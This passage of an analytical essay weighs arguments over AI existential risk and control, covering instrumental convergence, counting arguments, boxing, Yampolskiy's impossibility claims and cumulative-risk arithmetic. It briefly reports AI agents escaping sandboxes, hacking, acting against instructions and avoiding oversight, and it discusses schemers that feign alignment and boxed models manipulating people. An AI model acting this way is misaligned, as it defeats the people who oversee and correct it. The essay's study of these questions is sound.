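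The first reason holds only for jobs that end. Grace makes a similar point when she says that someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess should not spend the time gathering resources. A robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee indefinitely would always have a reason to stay on. On the fifth, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated much of the discussion, inferred that Russell feared armed defensive machines could have misaligned goals of their own. LeCun said he meant something closer to police, with authority over machines but not over people.

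Bengio suggested that LeCun and his co-author, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If the danger could kill everyone, the remaining 0.1 per cent means about eight million expected deaths. Their disagreement may therefore have been more about how much risk is tolerable than about robots. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that he often agreed with Russell and Bengio and that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points, but that the discussion was confused enough to disorient a newcomer.

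Bengio later became one of the most prominent people warning about self-preservation and deception in AI. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because his research pointed to a technical solution.

LeCun's position has hardly changed. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly. He does expect much more capable systems, and Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that AI could reach human level within five to ten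 years, probably with a different design from today's language models. He thinks such systems will be safe because engineers will build guardrails into their objectives, and he compares the task to making aircraft safe.

Tests in 2025 and 2026 found that some advanced models sometimes act against their instructions or try to avoid oversight. There were also incidents outside the laboratory, which LeCun blamed on leaky sandboxes, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from everything else. LeCun may well be right, but a leaky sandbox is a faulty brake, and his 2019 argument relied on competent engineers not forgetting the brakes. A leak also doesn't explain why an agent that got out was doing something its operators did not want.

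### Would a superintelligence be kind?

People have arguably become less violent as their societies have advanced, and some scholars expect the trend to continue in machines. Yampolskiy replies that Bostrom's thesis "directly" demonstrates that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. But the thesis itself needs defending, so it cannot demonstrate anything alone. If it is true, nobody can count on a superintelligence being kind, though most of the ones people build could still turn out to be.

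Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy give a more careful argument. Intelligence alone would make a machine good only if objective moral truths existed, the machine could discover them, and discovering them moved it to act. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Even if the first two hold, a machine might understand morality thoroughly and have no motivation to act on it. The survey also mentions intelligent people in sophisticated societies who show no benevolence. A few such people are enough to show that intelligence does not always make people benevolent, but it could still tend to.

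### From possible to likely

Some writers count possible goals to argue that a bad outcome is probable, not merely possible. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives a typical version: a superintelligence could have any of a vast number of goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival, so without a strong reason to expect a good goal, the outcome will probably be bad.

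Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers who are optimistic about control, tested this kind of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They applied it to a neural network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. The number of possible functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. Counting therefore predicts that the network will memorise its examples and fail at new ones, but it learned to add. Networks that fail this way do exist, since researchers who deliberately searched for them in another task found them close to the one that generalised well, but ordinary training still avoided them.

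This defeats any argument that relies on counting alone, including the argument that most AIs would be schemers, meaning AIs that behave well during training so they can pursue other goals later. It does not prove that a trained AI will be safe, because adding has one right answer, while two patterns of behaviour can look identical in training and then differ in a new situation. Belrose and Pope list behaviour in unfamiliar situations among the major open questions.

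Grace reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how AI learns values with how it learns human faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argued that leaving a single value such as boredom out of an AI's goals could ruin the future. She replies that a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but AI trained on many photographs almost never does. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its errors may be no larger than the differences between one decent person and another. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have learned the intended values, because its real goals could be almost anything.

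She also doubts that useful AI has to pursue its goals relentlessly. A program built from a huge number of simple rules ("if in the hallway, go north") could tidy a house reliably without looking for a strange new way to do it. Companies have a reason to prefer such systems if relentless ones keep behaving in harmful ways no one expected. She wrote her list to expose gaps in the case for existential risk, and she thought some of them could be filled. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace’s AI x-risk counterarguments*, replied that existing work answers her points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them.

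In an earlier essay, Pope and Belrose put the risk of extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, says he is much more pessimistic. Part of the dispute is about how much it helps that developers can inspect every number inside a model. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having the numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research on understanding them is slow.

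Yampolskiy's replies don't help decide between these views, because he aims to show only that harm is possible. Such an argument is also hard to disprove. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, arguing that their case includes no theory that data could refute.

### Accidents, robots and public attention

The titles of two chapters in the 2023 episode concern whether robots will make the risks salient and whether accidents will increase. Yampolskiy had been publishing on AI accidents for years. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) concludes from a history of AI failures that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. It predicts, for example, that AI doctors will misdiagnose patients and that a robot on Mars will misjudge the ground and fall into a crater. It also predicts that failures will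 become more frequent and more severe in proportion to AI's capability. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2019) expects both frequency and severity to increase steadily, and warns that a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

Past failures are poor evidence for that last warning, since people recovered from every one of them. A simple count of incidents also cannot confirm that failures grow with capability. Yampolskiy is credited as a contributor to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, but the number of known incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it fails and how many failures they report. The count would rise tenfold if use grew tenfold, the failure rate halved and people reported twice as large a share of failures. A count also gives a silly chatbot answer the same weight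 as a fatal crash, unless someone grades the incidents. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, link the growing number of accidents to ubiquity as well as capability, which is more plausible than capability alone.

AI failures do not necessarily change minds. A worried researcher sees an agent that gets out of its sandbox as an early warning, while LeCun sees an engineering fault that engineers can fix. The effect of robots might be even harder to predict. A humanoid machine is easier to fear than a program in a data centre, but Yampolskiy suspects that many AI researchers already associate talk of risk with the *Terminator* films and dismiss it for that reason. More robots on the streets could strengthen that association and draw attention to physical machines, when much of the danger he describes would come through the internet.

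The surge of public alarm about AI in September 2026 began largely with a researcher's resignation. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces it to 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Warnings from Anthropic's alignment science lead and its chief executive followed. News of hacking by OpenAI's agents also contributed to the alarm.

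Even so, some well-informed skeptics were not persuaded. Franzen remained more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was a science-fiction term and that the summer's debate was "totally frustrating". He said many young people at AI companies were naive and had never built real products, and that resigning let them feel virtuous when they already had their stock options.

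## Can advanced AI be made safe, and how much risk is acceptable?

Some people accept that advanced AI could be dangerous but see no point in working on its safety yet, because researchers have no superintelligence to experiment on. Yampolskiy answered in 2021 that he and others had already published a great deal of safety research. But the amount of published research doesn't show that its results will apply to a machine nobody has built.

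A better defence is that some early work anticipated today's problems. Yampolskiy worked on boxing, which means confining an AI to a sandbox. In September 2026 he told The Great Simplification that companies now do basically what he and his colleagues first suggested, such as denying a model direct access to the hardware and limiting who can interact with it. He thinks this makes AI "safer, not safe", because a model can manipulate people through whatever they let it show them. He also said he had predicted in 2012 that AI would escape any confinement, and that the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was further evidence. One escape doesn't prove that every confinement will fail. But researchers did identify the weakness long before any agent could exploit it, and the objection is that such work is impossible.

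Other people think safety research is futile because nobody can control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy replied in 2021 that this was still one of the most important open questions, and that "not trying is the first step towards failure". His reply depends on the question being open, but his own papers try to show that control is impossible. In *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen give a reason for safety research that holds even if it is. They argue that people may never make AI completely safe, but can make it safer in proportion to their efforts.

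### The doomed rock climber

In the philosophy paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that making AI "safer" could be worse than doing nothing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. If someone gives it to her, she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

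In the AI version, a failure is an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Safety measures make the expected outcome worse if such a failure is certain, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and the measures delay the failure until the system is more powerful.

The philosophers test their argument on the case of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but the total falls from 432,000 to 430,000. Delaying the first disaster is therefore harmful only if it makes the later ones worse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the loss of the village might prompt the town to protect itself.

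Yampolskiy has given a reason to doubt that. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, he compares AI accidents to vaccines, saying that twelve people die, everyone else is still here, and developers carry on. If people learn nothing from small disasters, allowing such disasters only adds to the deaths. A third option is to talk the climber down. The philosophers mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument, and Yampolskiy now wants something similar.

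### Predicting and explaining a smarter mind

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a short proof by contradiction that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The proof is plausible when applied to predicting every decision in every situation. It fails for individual decisions, since a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when the rules allow only one. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict decisions better than chance. He points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know each move in advance but knew it would try to win.

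Safety depends more on knowing what a system will try to achieve and what it will never do than on knowing each step it will take. But a list of forbidden steps is likely to be incomplete. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that squirrels plotting to kill humans would never think of the methods humans could use. People guarding against a superintelligence might likewise fail to think of the methods it could use.

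Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. For example, a neural network might decide on loans using 100 facts about each applicant. A bank that names only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed. If it gives the applicant all 100 along with the network's internal numbers, the applicant learns nothing useful.

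He supports this with a result about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still recover each of them. Likewise, he argues, no method can turn every decision into a simpler explanation without losing information.

The result shows that some strings can't be compressed, but it doesn't show that the decisions people care about are among them. An AI could also restrict itself to decisions it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best decisions, but that doesn't make explanation impossible. A hospital might accept slightly worse decisions that its doctors could check.

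Even a perfect explanation might be too long or complex for anyone to follow. In 2021 Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute suggested to Yampolskiy that this need not be a disaster, because parents simplify their reasons for children and still look after them. Yampolskiy agreed that a superintelligence might look after people in this way, but said that they would then have surrendered control to it.

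### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy presents his paradox about control in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Suppose an AI must follow every order exactly, and someone tells it to "Disobey!" To obey, it must disobey the order, but if it disobeys, it has done what the order asked. Both choices lead to a contradiction, so no AI can follow every possible order. Yampolskiy modelled the paradox on the sentence "This sentence is false" and on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

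We can learn very little about advanced AI from the paradox, because it doesn't depend on intelligence. A soldier who receives the same order is in the same position, yet armies still control their soldiers. Engineers could make the AI reject contradictory orders without its owner losing anything useful. One reader of the summary by Yampolskiy and colleagues complained that its arguments relied on "grossly non-central semantics". Another, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the original paper and undersold the survey of impossibility results from other fields.

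The paper also presents a more serious dilemma about control. A self-driving car that obeys "Stop the car!" literally brakes in the middle of a motorway, while one that does whatever it calculates is best leaves the passenger no longer in charge. A better-designed car would pull over first, but Yampolskiy and colleagues argue that such compromises trade control against safety "without guaranteeing either".

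That is true, but drivers have no guarantee that their brakes will work either. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022), concludes that people cannot "fully" control advanced AI. Much of the dispute is about whether partial control would be enough.

### Worst cases and particular designs

The survey of other fields includes Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in some particular way, such as deleting a file. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that if aliens sent us the code for a superintelligence, we could not tell whether it was friendly by reading it. Even if we ran it for ten minutes without harm, it might decide to kill us in the eleventh.

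Engineers, however, don't have to use code from aliens. Under Rice's theorem, people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they have designed to make the proof possible. For example, they can prove that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never delete a file. Proving a superintelligence safe would be enormously harder, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Yampolskiy answers that the code is arbitrary in practice, because perhaps only 10 in 100 AGI projects have a safety team. If so, the problem is partly negligence, which developers could correct. His better point is that developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules. He compares this to watering a plant and then testing what has grown.

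Even for these networks, the obstacle is often practical, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A network that reads a limited amount of text and stops after a fixed number of steps has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could in principle test them all. But if each input is 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has 4,699 digits.

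Perry suggested that very high confidence might be enough without a proof. Yampolskiy replied that a system making a billion decisions a minute would fail on its first day even if it were almost always right. Such a system would make about 526 trillion decisions a year. To keep the yearly chance of any failure below 1 per cent, each decision's chance of failure would have to be below about 2 in 100 quadrillion, assuming failures are independent.

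His reply is a good warning about scale, but he treats every failure as fatal. Most bad decisions do limited damage, and people or other systems can catch some of them. The relevant number is the chance of a failure that nobody can recover from, which could be far smaller than the chance of a bad decision.

### A perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy's best-known argument also considers how long a system must stay safe. He compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, an imaginary device that runs forever without a source of energy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that developers would have to create the most complex software ever on the first try, with no bugs, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. It would have to stay safe while it learned, changed itself and dealt with malicious people.

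A small yearly risk does add up. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63 per cent. But the result depends heavily on whether the yearly risk changes:

| Yearly risk, starting at 1% | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Rises by 3% of its value each year | 99.8% |
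| Stays the same | 63% |
| Falls by 10% of its value each year | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | Just under 2% |

If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total stays below 2 per cent even over a million years, because 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on never exceeds 2. Catastrophe becomes certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up without limit. To argue that catastrophe will eventually happen, Yampolskiy therefore needs a reason why the risk won't fall quickly enough to keep that sum limited.

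Yampolskiy has offered several reasons to doubt that advanced AI can be made safe, including that AI keeps gaining abilities and that defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs only one weakness. Cappelen and colleagues add that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, so its reliability may be limited. If that limit kept the yearly risk at 0.1 per cent, the cumulative risk would be about 9.5 per cent after one century and 63 per cent after ten.

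The podcast's host thought incremental progress could reduce the risk by letting developers study each model and prepare for the next. Yampolskiy replied that testing can show that a model is dangerous but can never prove that it is safe, since a model might behave well until it had a reason not to. He also thinks a model could become dangerous during training, before anyone tests it.

The comparison with perpetual motion exaggerates how much anyone knows about whether AI can be made safe. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because they would violate the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in science, but no comparable law sets a minimum level of risk from AI.

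### How much risk is too much?

Yampolskiy puts the burden of proof on developers, but he also writes in the 2021 taxonomy that the best they can hope to show is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". If developers may not proceed without proof and proof is unattainable, the rule amounts to a ban. He also says that anyone who claims the control problem is solvable must prove it. That is fair, but he claims that it is unsolvable, so he must prove that too, and the lack of a solution so far is not proof.

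People can refuse a risk without settling that question. Under the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that nobody should create something they cannot control or that could kill large numbers of people, and the host likened this rule to the precautionary principle. Yampolskiy believes that following it would mean giving up little, because narrow systems built for one job, such as predicting how proteins fold, could provide the benefits. If curing ageing or most diseases required general superintelligence, following the rule would mean giving up far more.

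Fridman pointed out that Americans accept tens of thousands of road deaths a year for the benefits of cars. Yampolskiy answered that people have data about cars, while building superintelligence would be an experiment on eight billion people. They could not give informed consent, he said, because nobody understands what they would be consenting to.

The "Let's Gamble" objection in the 2021 list is that only a few possible AIs are malicious, so people may get lucky. A better argument for gambling is that AI might save people who would otherwise die during a delay. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. In a population of eight billion, that would save 400 million lives on average. But about 60 million people die each year, so if the AI would have prevented all deaths, about 600 million people would die because of the delay. The gamble then looks reasonable,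 at least until we count the future generations who would never live if humanity went extinct. Yampolskiy's refusal to gamble is easier to defend if we give those generations a lot of weight.

He also wrote, in response to people who consider superintelligence almost impossible, that even the tiniest probability, multiplied by the infinite value of the universe, counts against their skepticism. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued similarly that a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven was reason enough to believe in God.

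A well-known objection to Pascal's wager is that another god might punish believers. Similarly, a superintelligence might destroy a universe of infinite value, but it might also save one from some other disaster. Building it and refusing to build it then both carry an infinite expected loss, so we can't compare expected losses to decide which is worse. A risk of one in a trillion also counts the same as a risk of one in two, because infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity. If the value is very large but finite, the size of the probability matters again, and skeptics can dispute it. Yampolskiy and colleagues don't need to assume infinite value, since they argue that the chance of misaligned AGI is not small.

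### What would show who was right?

The 2023 episode has a chapter called "Will we know who was right about AI?" Extinction would prove the pessimists right, but nobody would be alive to know it. Survival is weak evidence when the predicted risk is small. If someone thinks a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent are equally likely, ten years without a catastrophe should lower their probability for the higher figure only from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent.

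Bolder predictions are easier to test. If the yearly risk were 50 per cent, the chance of surviving ten years would be about one in a thousand. In September 2026 Yampolskiy said that AI companies would probably build general superintelligence in 2027, although he did not know how long self-improvement would take to "fully blow up". If superintelligence arrives and people remain in control for decades, that should count heavily against his view. But he has also said that such a system might wait a decade or more while it gathered resources. Unless he sets a limit on that wait, he could explain any period of safety by saying that the AI was still waiting.

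He did give Fridman one condition that people could check in advance. He would accept developers going ahead if, before training a model, they could correctly list everything it would be able to do. No one can do that today, and a complete list is a very high standard, but increasingly accurate forecasts would still be evidence that the risk was falling.

### From an open question to a permanent ban

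In 2021 Yampolskiy still called the control problem open. *Limits to the Controllability of AGI* says that no safe design for a superintelligence exists, but urges researchers to increase their efforts and suggests considering moratoriums and partial bans. By 2024 Fridman was introducing him as someone who put the chance that AGI would destroy civilisation above 99.99 per cent. In September 2026 he said on The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough and called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He said it had taken him almost a decade to realise that he would not be able to control such machines.

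Yampolskiy explained in 2026 that his figure of 99 per cent "just represents the impossibility" of building a superintelligence that people can control, much as someone would put the odds of building a perpetual motion machine at zero. The figure isn't a measurement, and it applies only if someone builds a superintelligence. It also concerns control, whereas the host had asked about extinction. Yampolskiy and colleagues write that losing control doesn't necessarily mean an existential risk, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might ignore people, as people ignore ants. Yampolskiy thinks an uncontrolled system will eventually do something to people, but his impossibility arguments don't show what it would do.

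Fridman said that engineers building the leading systems usually put the chance of AGI killing everyone at 1 to 20 per cent. Many researchers who take the danger seriously also think people can reduce it. *On Controllability of AI* quotes several who think control may be solvable, including Stuart Russell and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Bengio has also become more hopeful about a technical solution.

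The disagreement affects which policies each side should support. If research cannot lower the risk, as Yampolskiy believes, its main use is to gain time, which helps only if people use it to stop building advanced AI. He admits that rivals would replace any company that stopped alone, so he wants the United States and China to make all the companies stop together. A researcher who puts the risk at 20 per cent, and thinks ten years of work could halve it, has good reason to support a long pause. Whether to support a permanent ban as well depends on whether the remaining 10 per cent is still too high.
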